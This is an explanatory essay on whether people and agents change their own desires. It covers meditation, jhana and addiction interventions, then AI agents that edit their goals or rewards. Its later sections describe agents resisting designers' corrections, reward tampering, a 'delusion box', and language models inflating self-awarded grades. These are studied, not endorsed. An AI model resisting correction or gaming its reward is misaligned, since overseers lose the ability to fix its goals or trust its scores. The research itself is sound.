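The phone bonus gives some support to this idea, because people kept using social media less for at least six weeks after the payments stopped. But the effect shrank from 56 minutes to 12, and people may have changed their routines without wanting social media any less. A person who deletes Facebook to earn a bonus may not bother to reinstall it. The bonus also paid people to use the apps less but didn't block the apps, so a restriction might have a different effect.

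In the same experiment, the researchers never removed the limits to see what participants would do. If the limits had been weakening the habit, their effect should have grown over the weeks, but it declined slightly, to 19 minutes a day in the final week. Perhaps the desire did weaken, but people became less strict with themselves at the same rate. People with limits reported less mindless use and less difficulty putting down their phones. These changes were small, though, and people may have found it easier to stop because the apps closed themselves.

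The payments in Chennai did not lead to a lasting reduction in drinking, which is unsurprising because the men had drunk almost as much as before, only later in the day. A restriction that leaves some hours free gives the habit little chance to weaken. The one sec users made fewer attempts to open their apps, which is closer to a change in desire. But they may have been avoiding an irritating wait, and their overuse came back during breaks.

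Setting limits may not make people more confident in their self-control either. *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes* describes a trial of Wellspent, an app that interrupts people with a full-screen reminder when they reach a limit they have set. Participants spent less time on the apps that troubled them most, but they did not become significantly more confident that they could control their use.

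Experience with a restriction seems to make people more willing to accept it again. At the end of his study, Schilbach offered all the men the same choice between the sobriety incentive and a fixed payment. Among those who had never had the incentive, 31 per cent preferred it to a fixed 150 rupees. The figure was about 14 percentage points higher among those who had been on it for three weeks. These men had learned what it was like to arrive sober, and more of them were willing to pay for the incentive. They still wanted to drink, and most of them still did after leaving the office.

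## Meditation and the loosening of desire

Meditators try to change how they respond to a desire, whereas a phone limit closes an app but may not reduce the desire to use it. Someone who meditates to stop drinking practises feeling the urge to drink without acting on it. Other meditators learn to produce intense pleasure by concentrating. This ability is something like having a brain electrode that gives pleasure at the press of a button, yet many of them soon lose interest in it.

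### Having a craving without acting on it

Mindfulness means paying attention to present experience without judging it. *Behavioral Treatments for Alcohol Use Disorder and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* describes one of its aims as "nonattached acceptance" of both pleasant and unpleasant experiences. For the smoker, the proposed process goes roughly as follows:

1. Something unpleasant, such as stress or nicotine withdrawal, sets off a craving. In the past she has smoked and felt relief, and so has learned to smoke whenever she feels this way.
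2. She notices the craving early and observes its parts, perhaps a tightness in her chest and the thought that she needs a cigarette.
3. She neither smokes nor tries to push the craving away.
4. The craving rises and then fades, so she learns that the discomfort can end without a cigarette.
5. After many repetitions, discomfort is less likely to make her smoke. The craving may also weaken, because she no longer rewards it.

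If this account is right, her behaviour could improve before her craving weakens. A craving questionnaire might not show the benefit, and her score might even rise at first as she starts to notice urges she used to obey automatically.

The best-known treatment of this kind is mindfulness-based relapse prevention. Groups of patients meet weekly for eight weeks and combine meditation with standard relapse prevention, which teaches people to recognise and cope with tempting situations. Bowen and colleagues (2014) tested it at a non-profit addiction agency in Washington state. According to *Exploration of Effective Substance Use Relapse Prevention Programmes for the Youth*, they randomly assigned patients to the mindfulness course, standard relapse prevention, or the usual 12-step programme and education. All the patients had completed a first phase of treatment, so they presumably wanted to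 stay off drugs or alcohol.

*Impact of Continuing Care on Recovery From Substance Use Disorder* reports that over the next year, patients on either course were less likely to relapse than those on the usual programme. Patients on the standard course went longer before they first used drugs. But at 12 months, those on the mindfulness course reported fewer days of drug use and heavy drinking than either other group.

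This mixed result fits the proposed mechanism fairly well. A person who has learned to tolerate discomfort may still lapse, but may be less likely to respond to the misery of a lapse by using again. The result could also be due to chance, since the trial compared several outcomes at several times. A later meta-analysis of nine trials found no difference in relapse between the mindfulness course and comparable treatments. Meditation therefore seems to work about as well as the established alternative.

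Direct tests of the mechanism have given conflicting results. *Mindfulness-based programs for substance use disorders* describes an analysis of two trials at the same treatment programme. In the first, patients on the mindfulness course became more mindful than those on usual treatment, and this statistically accounted for their lower craving. In the second, more mindful patients again craved less, but the course had not made people more mindful. The programme may have added mindfulness to its usual treatment between the trials, which would hide the course's effect. Craving less may also make it easier to be mindful.

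Many of the trials are small, and participants miss much of the training. *Mindfulness interventions for craving reduction in substance use disorders and behavioral addictions* lists one that assigned 44 smokers to recorded mindfulness exercises or sham meditation, and only 32 remained two weeks later. In a Hong Kong pilot with 81 drug users, participants were very satisfied with the course but attendance was only 57.4 per cent, according to *The feasibility of mindfulness‐based relapse prevention for adults with substance use disorders*.

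### Jhana, or pleasure by concentration

Buddhist texts describe eight states of deep concentration called jhanas. A meditator typically enters the first by attending to a pleasant sensation until it starts a loop, which Chapin's *Pure Pleasure Isn't What You Want, or, Notes on the Jhānas* describes as feeling good about feeling good, and then feeling even better. People often compare the first jhana to a prolonged orgasm. The next three are calmer and progress from joy to contentment to equanimity, and the last four contain less and less of ordinary experience.

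Other people can't easily check such claims. After the psychiatrist Scott Alexander wrote about jhana on his blog, he counted 21 readers who said they had experienced it and seven who were fairly sure it wasn't real as described (*Highlights From The Comments On Jhanas*).

Brain scans offer some support. In *Case Study of Ecstatic Meditation*, Hagerty, Isaacs and colleagues (2013) scanned a man with about 6,000 hours of practice. He compared the second jhana to unwrapping exactly the present he had wished for. During it, activity rose in his nucleus accumbens, one of the regions where surgeons place electrodes. Activity fell in areas that control movement, so he wasn't producing the pleasure by subtly rocking his body. The rise in the nucleus accumbens was only moderate, but Hagerty and colleagues suggest that a modest reward signal feels overwhelming when much of the rest of the brain is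 quiet.

More recent studies also rely on very few people. *Manufacturing Bliss*, an article in Asterisk magazine by a writer who learned jhana herself, mentions a 2023 case study that found distinctive patterns of brain activity in one meditator. In *Dynamic brain states underlying advanced concentrative absorption meditation*, Treves, Yang and colleagues (2025) scanned one person during 27 sessions and identified three brain states that differed between jhana and ordinary activity. These results make it less likely that meditators are inventing their experiences, but they don't show how pleasant jhana is or how often people return to it outside a study.

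### What people do once they can enter it

Nick Cammarata, an AI researcher, did much to popularise jhana in Silicon Valley. *My Week at the Buzzy Meditation Retreat That Promises Bliss on Demand* (Bajekal, 2024) reports that he taught himself to enter it after about 1,000 hours of meditation. In posts from October 2022, reproduced in *Nick Cammarata on Jhana* (Alexander, 2022), he wrote that he would choose jhana over the best casual sex he could imagine. Yet he didn't do it much, and usually forgot that he could. He compared himself to someone who had once been constantly thirsty for good feelings and had finally drunk enough. He later told Asterisk that he rarely practises jhana any more.

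Others have also cut back, for somewhat different reasons. Chapin made jhana the core of his meditation for two months but now enters it only once or twice a month, because he found that pleasure without company, purpose or novelty soon became monotonous. The Asterisk writer reached the first jhana in her first hour of practice at a retreat. Within two days she found it sickly and overwhelming and wanted to stop, but she kept entering it involuntarily. The next day it was enjoyable again, though no longer very interesting. One of Alexander's readers said he had come to prefer the calmer jhanas because the first was too pleasurable.

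Some people do carry on. Stephen Zerfas practised daily for two years before he learned that the state was called jhana, and he later described bringing a little of it into walks with his partner. He co-founded Jhourney, a company that runs jhana retreats.

Alexander suggests that jhana, if Cammarata describes it correctly, is an extreme case of pleasure that barely makes people want more. That would be almost the reverse of what happened to the woman with the dial, who kept pursuing a sensation she seems hardly to have enjoyed. But this explanation fits Cammarata much better than it fits Chapin and the Asterisk writer, who seem to have liked the first jhana less as it became familiar and so had an ordinary reason to want it less.

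### Why it doesn't seem to become compulsive

The simplest explanation is that jhana takes effort. Chapin points out that most people need to concentrate to enter it, which makes it difficult to combine with other activities or use to numb pain. *The Concentration States (Shamatha Jhanas)*, from the online meditation manual MCTB, warns that the depth of concentration can fade fairly quickly without regular practice. Some people may therefore fall out of the habit without ever deciding to stop, as most users of mental health apps do. But one of Alexander's readers said he could enter jhana in about a second. If he is right, effort can't explain why practised meditators don't overuse it.

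A more interesting possibility is that craving jhana makes it harder to reach. The reader who preferred the calmer jhanas recalled that at first he would see the wave of pleasure coming and grasp for it, which took him away from it. In Buddhist theory, suppressing sensory desire is likewise a cause of jhana. An electrode, by contrast, delivers its current no matter how desperately someone presses the button. If craving blocks jhana, a person who became desperate for it would lose access until the desperation passed. The Asterisk writer's involuntary episodes don't contradict this, because she was trying to avoid the state when they happened.

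The people who learn jhana may also be at unusually low risk of overusing it. Cammarata believed he was happier than 99 per cent of people before he learned it, and Chapin says he could do it only after he got over his self-hatred. Most of the 43 people at the retreat Bajekal attended were young, affluent technology workers. Patients who take extra levodopa often say they are escaping fear or low mood, and people who feel that way may find jhana especially hard to enter. If so, the people most likely to overuse a source of pleasure would be the least likely to reach jhana.

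Many meditators also learn to distrust pleasure. Teachers in the modern Vipassana movement often saw jhana as a hedonistic distraction from liberation. The meditation teacher Shaila Catherine told Bajekal that a mark of mastery is "dispassion toward pleasure, not seeking it on demand". A student who hears this may really become less attached, or may be embarrassed to admit an attachment. These warnings probably had less influence on Cammarata, who taught himself, or on people who learn at Jhourney's secular retreats. But Zerfas sells those retreats and Cammarata is a minor investor in the company, so both benefit financially if people think jhana is harmless.

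Jhourney's customers could provide better evidence than these volunteers. By August 2024 the company had taught over 400 people and claimed that more than two thirds of them, which is at least 267 people, had reached jhana. If a survey found that none of those 267 had become compulsive, we could be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate among people like them was below 1.1 per cent. The researchers would have to define jhana, because some teachers say that Jhourney's customers reach only a milder state. They would also need to include people who no longer talk to the company.

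Access to jhana doesn't reliably reduce other desires either. Chapin says it didn't change his desire for pleasure, sexual or otherwise, and another meditator told Alexander that he still enjoys casual sex. Several famous meditation teachers have been involved in sex scandals, including one who taught courses on jhana.

### Less motivation, but no worse performance

A much shorter and less dramatic kind of meditation can make people less keen to work. In *Mindfulness Meditation Impairs Task Motivation but Not Performance*, Hafenbrack and Vohs (2018) had people listen to a meditation recording for 8 to 15 minutes before a task. In most of the experiments, the comparison group heard a recording telling them to let their minds wander. In the third experiment, the comparison groups read the news or wrote about their month. Participants then rated their motivation and said how many minutes they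 were willing to spend on the task.

| People | Task | Motivation after meditating | Performance after meditating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 109 | Difficult anagrams | Lower | Not measured |
| 148 | Editing a job seeker's letters, for up to 30 minutes | Lower | No clear difference |
| 199 | Anagrams, for 5 minutes | Lower | Better (3.1 solved, against 2.4) |
| 90 | Copying legal text, for 2 minutes | Lower | No clear difference |
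| 99 | Thinking of uses for a brick, for 2 minutes | Not measured | No clear difference |

Hafenbrack and Vohs then combined these results with their unpublished experiments. Across six experiments with 745 people, meditation lowered motivation by 0.28 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, about 61 per cent of people who hadn't meditated would be more motivated than the average person who had. Across 14 experiments with 1,588 people, meditation had no significant effect on performance.

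The researchers suggest that meditators think less about the future and feel less energetic, which makes them less eager to start a task. But meditation also lets people put aside their worries and concentrate better, so the two effects may cancel out. Performance may also have held up because the tasks were short. Three of the four that measured it lasted five minutes or less, and someone with little enthusiasm can still work properly for two minutes. Lower motivation might do more damage to a project that takes months.

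The researchers had chosen all of these tasks. In *No Effects of a Brief Mindfulness Intervention on Controlled Motivation and Amotivation*, Oberleiter, Wainig and colleagues (2022) instead asked people to name a personal goal for the coming week. Some then followed a ten-minute guided meditation, while others watched a video about emojis. The meditators' motivation to pursue their goal because they enjoyed or valued it rose by about half a standard deviation. Meditation had no meaningful effect on motivation from external pressure or reward, or on the feeling of having no reason to act.

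There is only weak evidence that meditation makes people less interested in tasks set by others and more interested in their own goals. Oberleiter and colleagues randomly assigned 147 people but could analyse only 91, because the rest dropped out or cut the recording short. With so few people, they could easily have missed a fall in external motivation as small as the one Hafenbrack and Vohs found. A better experiment would ask the same people about both kinds of task.

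### Changes that meditators did not seek

Longer practice can bring more serious changes. Lindahl, Fisher and colleagues (2017), in *The varieties of contemplative experience*, interviewed Western Buddhists about difficult or unexpected effects of meditation. They identified 59 kinds of experience in seven areas, one of which covers changes in motivation. According to *Doing no harm in mindfulness-based programs*, 73 per cent of the 60 meditators reported moderate to severe impairment in at least one area. For 72 per cent, the difficulties began during or shortly after a retreat.

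These figures don't show how common such problems are, because the researchers accepted only people who had experienced difficulties. *Unpleasant meditation-related experiences in regular meditators* cites a broader survey of 342 meditators, 25.4 per cent of whom reported unwanted effects. Most of those effects were temporary and didn't require people to stop meditating. The survey counted unwanted effects of every kind, so the share who lost motivation must be smaller, unless some didn't regard the loss as unwanted. Clinical trials add little evidence because, according to Lindahl and colleagues, researchers don't actively check for harm in over three quarters of meditation studies.

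Lindahl and colleagues also found that people could judge similar experiences very differently. A monk who stops caring about money and status may have achieved what he set out to do, which would fulfil his second-order desires. An office worker who started meditating to sleep better may think she is depressed when she finds that she no longer cares about her job, and the change might frustrate her second-order desire to care about it.

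Patients on a relapse prevention course intend at least part of the change they are working towards, but the intentions of people who practise jhana are much less clear. Zerfas told Asterisk that people "come for the bliss and stay for the personality change". According to Bajekal, Cammarata was trying to find out whether his life could get even better. The drop in his craving for pleasure seems to have been a by-product he was glad of.

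The Asterisk writer went to her retreat just to see what her brain could do. She had thought of herself as lovably grumpy, but she came home finding colours brighter and strangers friendlier, and wondered whether her grumpiness was as fixed as she had believed. She was clearly pleased, but nobody had asked her beforehand whether she wanted to become more cheerful, and she was already in a better mood when she wrote about it.

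## Agents that can edit their own goals or rewards

A software agent could in principle change what it pursues much more precisely than a person can with a drug, an electrode or meditation, because its goal may be a few lines of code it can rewrite. Whether it would do so depends mainly on whether it judges the change by its current goal or by the new one. Doctors face much the same difficulty when a treatment changes how the patient judges the treatment.

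Theorists usually describe an agent's goal as a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a score. When they write that an agent wants something, they mean that it picks the actions it expects to lead to the highest score, not that it feels anything.

### Why an agent might protect its goal

In the best-known paper on the subject, *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. His argument runs roughly as follows:

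1. The agent picks whichever action it expects to achieve its present goal best.
2. Changing its goal is one of the actions it could take, and it can predict the result.
3. If it changes its goal, its later actions will serve the new goal.
4. Those actions will usually achieve the present goal less well.
5. Therefore the agent will usually leave its goal alone, and will try to stop anyone else from changing it.

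*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a conference talk, describes a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books after an arsonist suggests it. The agent would then destroy the books it had set out to protect. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes a chess robot that resists an attempt to make it value checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

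Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, make the same point with a person. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that he knows would make him want to kill people. He doesn't want to kill people, so he will probably refuse. He would presumably approve of the pill after taking it, but that gives him no reason to take it now. Yudkowsky and colleagues add that an AI's goals should be stable in this way only if it can correctly predict what its edits will do.

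The agent in this argument keeps its goal only because keeping it is the best way to achieve it. It need not be attached to the goal, unlike people who cling to the life they know, and it should give the goal up whenever doing so would achieve it better. Omohundro describes three cases in which an agent might change its utility function. It might delete part of a very long function to save storage, if it never expected to need that part. It might give itself a taste for revenge and reveal this to a rival, so that the rival would believe its threats. Or its utility function might refer to itself. If an agent's score were the length of time its stored utility function equaled zero, its best move would be to rewrite the function.

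*Rational agents have universal drives* also describes how hardship could lead an agent to change its goals. A system that had become very poor might accept payment to adopt the goal of promoting a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might accept partly altered goals to avoid destruction. In all of these cases, the agent still judges the change by its present goal.

### Caring about character, or about being corrected

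Omohundro supports the first step of his argument with a theorem from economics. An agent can waste its resources unless it behaves as if it were maximising some utility function. For example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will pay to travel in circles and never be better off by its own standards. A self-improving agent that found such a loop in its preferences would have a reason to remove it.

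This is a good reason to expect consistency, but an agent can be consistent whether its goal is about chess or its own honesty. The exception for utility functions that refer to themselves therefore seems more important than Omohundro suggests. He calls his example "a very obscure, reflective utility function", but Frankfurt's unwilling addict has roughly this kind of desire, since part of what he wants is not to want the drug. An agent that cared about its own character could likewise have a reason to remove a goal that didn't fit that character. The fourth step would then fail, because losing the goal would be part of what the agent was trying to achieve.

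An agent may also care about being corrected. One reason to build such an agent, according to Yudkowsky and colleagues, is that an AI with moral values fixed in 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. They suggest that an AI might instead do what we would tell it to do if we knew everything it knows. Such an agent could give up any particular value once it learned that people would reject that value on reflection.

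A defender of goal preservation can reply that the agent is still preserving a goal, but a higher-level one. It would accept corrections but resist an edit that made it stop accepting them. This reply seems right, but it makes the argument much less useful for predicting behaviour. We can't tell whether a robot will resist learning to value checkers unless we know whether its deepest goal is to play chess or to play whatever its owner likes.

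Critics have also imagined a harder offer for Gandhi, a pill that would make him far more intelligent but might change his values in ways he couldn't foresee without taking it. He can't decide from his present values alone, because greater intelligence would help him prevent killing but changed values might lead him to kill. The second step also requires him to predict the result, which he can't do. His choice is similar to the one in L. A. Paul's examples, where people must decide whether to become vampires.

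### Three ways to judge an edit

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues worked out mathematically which of three kinds of agent would edit themselves if they could make any edit at any time. A realistic agent judges the future by its present goal and foresees that an edit will change its behaviour. An ignorant agent also judges by its present goal but does not foresee that change. A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by whatever goal it will have then.

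Let *u* be the agent's present goal and *v* a goal it could adopt. Let *F*(*u*) be the future that would follow if it acted on *u*, and *F*(*v*) the future that would follow if it acted on *v*. In slightly simplified form, the three agents compare these scores:

| Agent | Score for keeping *u* | Score for switching to *v* |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | *u*(*F*(*u*)) | *u*(*F*(*v*)) |
| Hedonistic | *u*(*F*(*u*)) | *v*(*F*(*v*)) |
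| Ignorant | *u*(*F*(*u*)) | *u*(*F*(*u*)) |

Gandhi refuses the pill because he judges it as a realistic agent would. The smoker who considered a calming pill rated her present life 6 and a calmer life 4, but would rate the calmer life 9 once she was calm. A realistic agent with her ratings would compare 4 with 6 and refuse. A hedonistic agent would compare 9 with 6 and accept. An ignorant agent would compare 6 with 6 and have no preference.

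With more options, all three can choose differently. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a small grid world in which the designers want an agent to deliver diamonds. By mistake, its initial goal gives it 1 point for each rock it delivers and takes away 1 for each diamond. If it walks past a user, he corrects the goal, so diamonds earn a point and rocks lose one. It can also walk to a spot where it can make both rocks and diamonds worth a point. Suppose there are two rocks and one diamond, the direct route leads past the user, and any detour takes away 0.2 points.

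| Option | What the agent then delivers | Realistic score | Hedonistic score | Ignorant score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go round the user and keep the goal | Two rocks | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Walk past the user | One diamond | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Make everything worth a point | Two rocks and one diamond | 0.8 | 2.8 | 1.8 |

The realistic agent avoids the user because a correction would make it deliver a diamond, which is a loss under its present goal. The hedonistic agent makes everything worth a point and then collects everything. The ignorant agent expects to keep delivering rocks, so it takes the direct route and the user corrects it. Everitt and colleagues find the same three outcomes for closely related agents.

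The ignorant agent does best by the designers' scoring, with 1 point, followed by the hedonistic agent with −1 and the realistic agent with −2. Yet the 2016 paper concludes that only realistic agents will perform well. It measures performance by the agent's initial goal, which in effect assumes that the designers got that goal right. They need an agent that protects the goal if it is right, but that agent will also resist their attempts to fix a mistake in it. The ignorant agent did well in the grid only because the person in its path meant to help. It would also have walked into an edit that ruined a good goal.

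Mathematically, a hedonistic agent gets the highest possible total score by adopting a goal that gives every outcome the maximum score of 1. If each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, that total is 1 / (1 − 0.9), or 10. Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess program that changes its goal in this way by exploiting a bug in its text interface. It then has no reason to play good chess, and in the worst case its only aim is to survive so that it can keep receiving its score. An ignorant agent is indifferent to edits and may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent that starts with the best possible plan will only make edits that leave it acting just as well by its original goal.

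The proof about realistic agents assumes that the agent's utility depends only on what it does and observes in the world, and not on which edits it has made to itself. This matters for the objection about character because an agent with a second-order desire violates the assumption, and the theorem therefore doesn't show what it would do. The proof also assumes that the agent knows the consequences of every edit.

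Realistic agents have drawbacks besides resisting correction. If the designers intend the agent's goal to change as it learns what people value, a realistic agent will edit itself to stop the learning. It may also stop trying unfamiliar actions, because exploring usually lowers its expected score.

### The delusion box

An agent that can change what it observes has no need to edit its goal. In 2011 Ring and Orseau described a delusion box, an imaginary device that sits between an agent and the world and alters the agent's observations in any way the agent chooses. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) summarises their argument that agents that seek reward, try to reach a set goal, or try to predict their next observation would all choose to use the box, but agents that seek knowledge would not. An agent that seeks correct predictions, for example, could have the box show it the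 same thing for ever.

Suppose an agent seeks reward, each step gives between 0 and 1, and honest work gives *r* on average. Let *p* be the agent's estimate of the probability that the box exists. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least *p* per step, because a working box always gives 1. Ignoring it gives at most *pr* + (1 − *p*), because honest work might give as much as 1 if there is no box. Using the box is therefore better whenever *p* is above 1 / (2 − *r*). If *r* is 0.5, the agent only needs to be more than two thirds sure that the box exists. By exploring, it can bring *p* close to 1, and it will then use the box. Hibbard notes that these arguments fall short of complete proofs.

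Hibbard's reply is to base utility on a model of the world instead of on observations. The agent uses its observations and actions to infer what the world is like, then scores that inferred world. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs. He can't see them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and is satisfied that they are reasonably happy. Watching a film doesn't change his beliefs about them, because he knows the film is make-believe. An agent that knew it had switched on a delusion box could likewise discount what the box showed it, and would gain nothing by using the box.

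Omohundro makes a similar point about his chess robot, which might count its wins in a register in its memory. If its utility function rewards a high number in the register, the robot can increase the number without winning any games, but changing the register doesn't increase its utility if the function rewards the wins themselves.

This seems to answer the delusion box in principle, but it makes the designers' job harder. They have to describe what they care about before the agent has learned its model of the world, and the description may match nothing in that model. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) supports the solution with two worked examples but no general proof. The agent also needs an accurate model, though Hibbard points out that an agent without one has more immediate problems, just as he might shoot himself while drying his hair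 if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer.

In the same note he says he doesn't become a methamphetamine addict because he values his health and his wife, and he can predict that the drug would stop him from valuing them. This is Gandhi's reason for refusing the pill. It plausibly explains a calm decision never to start, but it poorly explains what happens once someone has a craving, since many addicts can make the same prediction and still take the drug.

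### Tampering with the reward

The delusion box is one form of what Everitt and colleagues call reward tampering, in which an agent improperly influences the process that produces its reward. The agent may change the reward function, the rule that turns information about the world into a reward. For example, some versions of a Super Mario game have a bug that lets a player run any code from inside the game, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score. The agent may instead feed the reward function false information. A self-driving car with a faulty GPS receiver might find a way to appear to have arrived and then stop driving. Everitt and colleagues classify the cases of Olds's rats and the woman with the dial as changing the reward function, and virtual reality as a way for people to feed theirs false information.

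They leave out cases where the designers wrote a bad rule. If a rule gives points for something useless, an agent that does it is exploiting the rule without tampering with it.

Researchers can find out when an agent has a reason to tamper with its reward function by drawing a diagram whose arrows show what causes what, from the agent's decisions to its rewards. An agent has a reason to bring something about only if it can and if doing so would increase its reward. If no chain of arrows runs from a decision through the reward function to a reward, the agent has no reason to interfere with the function. If there is such a chain, the agent might have a reason. The designer therefore tries to break the chain, which works however clever the agent is, whereas blocking access to the reward function works only until the agent finds a way around the block.

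Designers can have the agent score all its plans with its current reward function, so that it gains nothing by making a future function more generous. But if the agent foresees that a changed function would change its later actions, it will try to preserve the current one, as Omohundro predicted. If it instead plans as though it will always use the current function, it won't resist a correction, but it won't protect the function from accidents either. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that, of two standard learning algorithms, SARSA may tend to protect its reward function and Q-learning may tend not to. SARSA learns from the actions it goes on to take, while Q-learning learns about the best available action whether or not it takes it.

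Their version of the goal-preservation argument also explicitly assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, carries no useful information about the world, and scores states of the world rather than later versions of the function. If people can read the function, for instance, the first condition fails, and the agent may want to change the function to convince them that it will cooperate.

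Another design treats the user's corrections as evidence about a goal that the agent doesn't yet know. In the grid world, such an agent would go to the user as soon as possible to find out whether he wanted rocks or diamonds. It seeks correction, so preserving a goal doesn't have to mean resisting one's designers. But the agent might use extreme means to get evidence, such as interrogating the user by force. It may also ignore a genuine correction if its designers gave it a mistaken idea of how people express what they want.

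A related design avoids that mistake by having the agent pursue whatever goal the user would have given it if it had followed a fixed, harmless plan, so the agent gains nothing by manipulating the user. However, the agent may disregard a correction that the user would not have made under the harmless plan.

Everitt and colleagues address false information by building on Hibbard's idea and basing the reward on the agent's beliefs. An agent that needs accurate beliefs to plan has little reason to deceive itself, and one that hides the diamonds from its camera will still believe they are where it left them. But the reward function must interpret those beliefs correctly, or the agent may find beliefs that the function misinterprets.

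### Language models that grade themselves

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) gave two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, control of a reward. The models judged whether film reviews were positive, did single-digit arithmetic and wrote one-sentence summaries of news stories. Over 500 rounds of training, answers that earned more reward than usual became more likely.

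In one version, the reward came from an external score, and the models didn't grade themselves. In another, each model also graded its own answer, but the grade didn't affect the reward. In the last version, the model's grade was the reward. The last two versions used the same prompt, so any difference between them should come from whether the grade set the reward.

When Llama's reward was its own grade for its summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 out of 1 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. With an external reward, both were about 0.20. The models' grades for their summaries exceeded their accuracy by about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and by about 0.55 when it wasn't. Tying the grade to reward therefore added about 0.37, but more than half of the inflation was present without any incentive. Some of the 0.55 may come from the accuracy measure, which counts the words a summary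 shares with a reference text and can give a good summary a low score. On film reviews, the excess was about 0.20 when the grade was the reward and close to zero or negative when it wasn't.

Africa and Ting also prove that if a cheating action always gives a reward of 1 and honest work gives at most *r*, cheating is better by at least 1 − *r*, however much the agent values future rewards. If honest summaries get 0.2, the advantage is at least 0.8. But Mistral still got about 75 per cent of its arithmetic right while it inflated its grades, so a model can cheat and learn the task at the same time.

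The experiment shows convincingly that training on self-awarded grades produces high grades, but it provides much less evidence about whether a model would decide to tamper. The model wrote the grade as part of its output, and training made grades that had received high rewards more common, so the model didn't need to predict or plan anything. Africa and Ting caution that larger models might resist inflating their grades or might inflate them more subtly. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which language models trained in environments they could exploit went on to tamper with their own rewards.

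### Agents that could reset their needs

Metoyer's own study gave a different kind of agent a way to satisfy itself. The agents learned by trial and error to move through a small grid, pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. They earned a reward of up to 1 for reaching the goal. They also had three artificial needs, which were to see something new, pick something up and open a door. These needs grew over time, and the agents earned additional reward for reducing them.

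This second reward had a cap. An agent gained reward when its total need fell and lost reward when it rose, so what it earned by the end was the net drop. Each agent started with a total need of 0.75, so one that finished at 0.2 had earned 0.55. It could never earn more than 0.75 from its needs, so there seemed little to gain by cheating. Metoyer then gave some agents an extra action that reset all three needs to zero.

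Without the reset, 71 of 80 agents learned the task, compared with 2 of 80 with it. In another task with a key and a locked door, all 20 agents without the reset succeeded and none of the 20 with it did.

The agents could have earned more reward by solving the task than by giving it up. On each of 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, an agent could reset its needs once or twice, also solve the task, and earn at least 1.46 in total. The agents with the reset earned about 0.7. They never found the best plan, whereas the theory of self-editing agents describes what an agent would do if it had found it.

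The agents don't seem to have become compulsive about the reset either. Their actions stayed close to random throughout training. When the needs grew more slowly, they used the reset on between 6 and 10 per cent of steps, compared with the 14 per cent expected from choosing among the seven actions at random. Most picked up the key but seldom opened the door. This is most likely because frequent resets kept the needs low, so opening a door brought little relief and the agents lost the signal that would have guided them.

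A comparison within the study supports this. All 20 agents with needs but no reset learned the task, compared with 11 of 20 that had only the reward for reaching the goal and 1 of 20 that had both needs and a reset. Having needs helped considerably, but only when agents couldn't use a reset to satisfy them directly.

Metoyer then charged the agents for each reset.

| Price per reset | Agents that learned the task | Share of steps spent on resets |
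|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

Metoyer had predicted that agents would keep resetting at a penalty of 0.1 per reset and still fail the task. That penalty is larger than it looks, because an agent that reset its needs on 6.1 per cent of about 635 steps would do so 39 times and lose 3.9, over five times the most it could earn from its needs. At a penalty of 0.01, it would lose only 0.39. Metoyer tested the penalties only in the first task and tried nothing between 0.01 and 0.1, so the lowest penalty that works is unknown. Rickshaw drivers in Chennai faced a similar penalty, losing 60 rupees if they arrived drunk, but some of the drivers had chosen it themselves.

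## Language models given tools to change their own states

Metoyer's agents had to discover their reset by trial and error, but a language model can read a description of a tool and use it at once, by writing a line of text that other software carries out. In 2026 several teams gave models tools that altered either a temporary internal state or the standing instructions that shape their replies. Nobody let a model rewrite the goals that training had given it. The closest study asked models whether they would accept such a change.

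### How a steering vector becomes a tool

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a long list of numbers, called its activations, which determine what the model writes next. A steering vector is a list of the same length that is added to the activations while the model is running, to push the output toward something such as calm or distress.

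Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, built a vector for valence, meaning how good or bad a state is:

1. They had another model write 56 short first-person passages for each of four pleasant states, such as relief, and four unpleasant ones, such as dread. It also wrote 96 neutral passages.
2. They ran the passages through the model they wanted to steer and averaged its activations at the middle layer.
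3. They subtracted the average for the unpleasant passages from the average for the pleasant ones.
4. They removed the ten main ways in which the neutral passages differed from one another, since those had little to do with mood.

The result is a vector, *v*. At dose *d*, the software replaces the model's activations *h* with *h* + *d* × *ρ* × *R* × *v*/|*v*|, where *R* is the typical size of the activations. The fraction *ρ* is set so that a dose of 1 is about the strongest at which the model still writes coherent text. For OLMo-2-32B, an open model, *ρ* was 0.3, so a dose of 1 added a push 30 per cent as large as the typical activations. A dose of −1 pushes equally hard towards the unpleasant passages.

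The vector becomes a tool when the model's prompt lists a command for it. If the model writes the command, the software adds the vector while the model produces its next reply.

### Removing an unpleasant state

Berg and Kaiser told OLMo that it was in a "technical configuration session". The model gave two ordinary replies, then two more while they steered it. They told it only that they were applying an adjustment.

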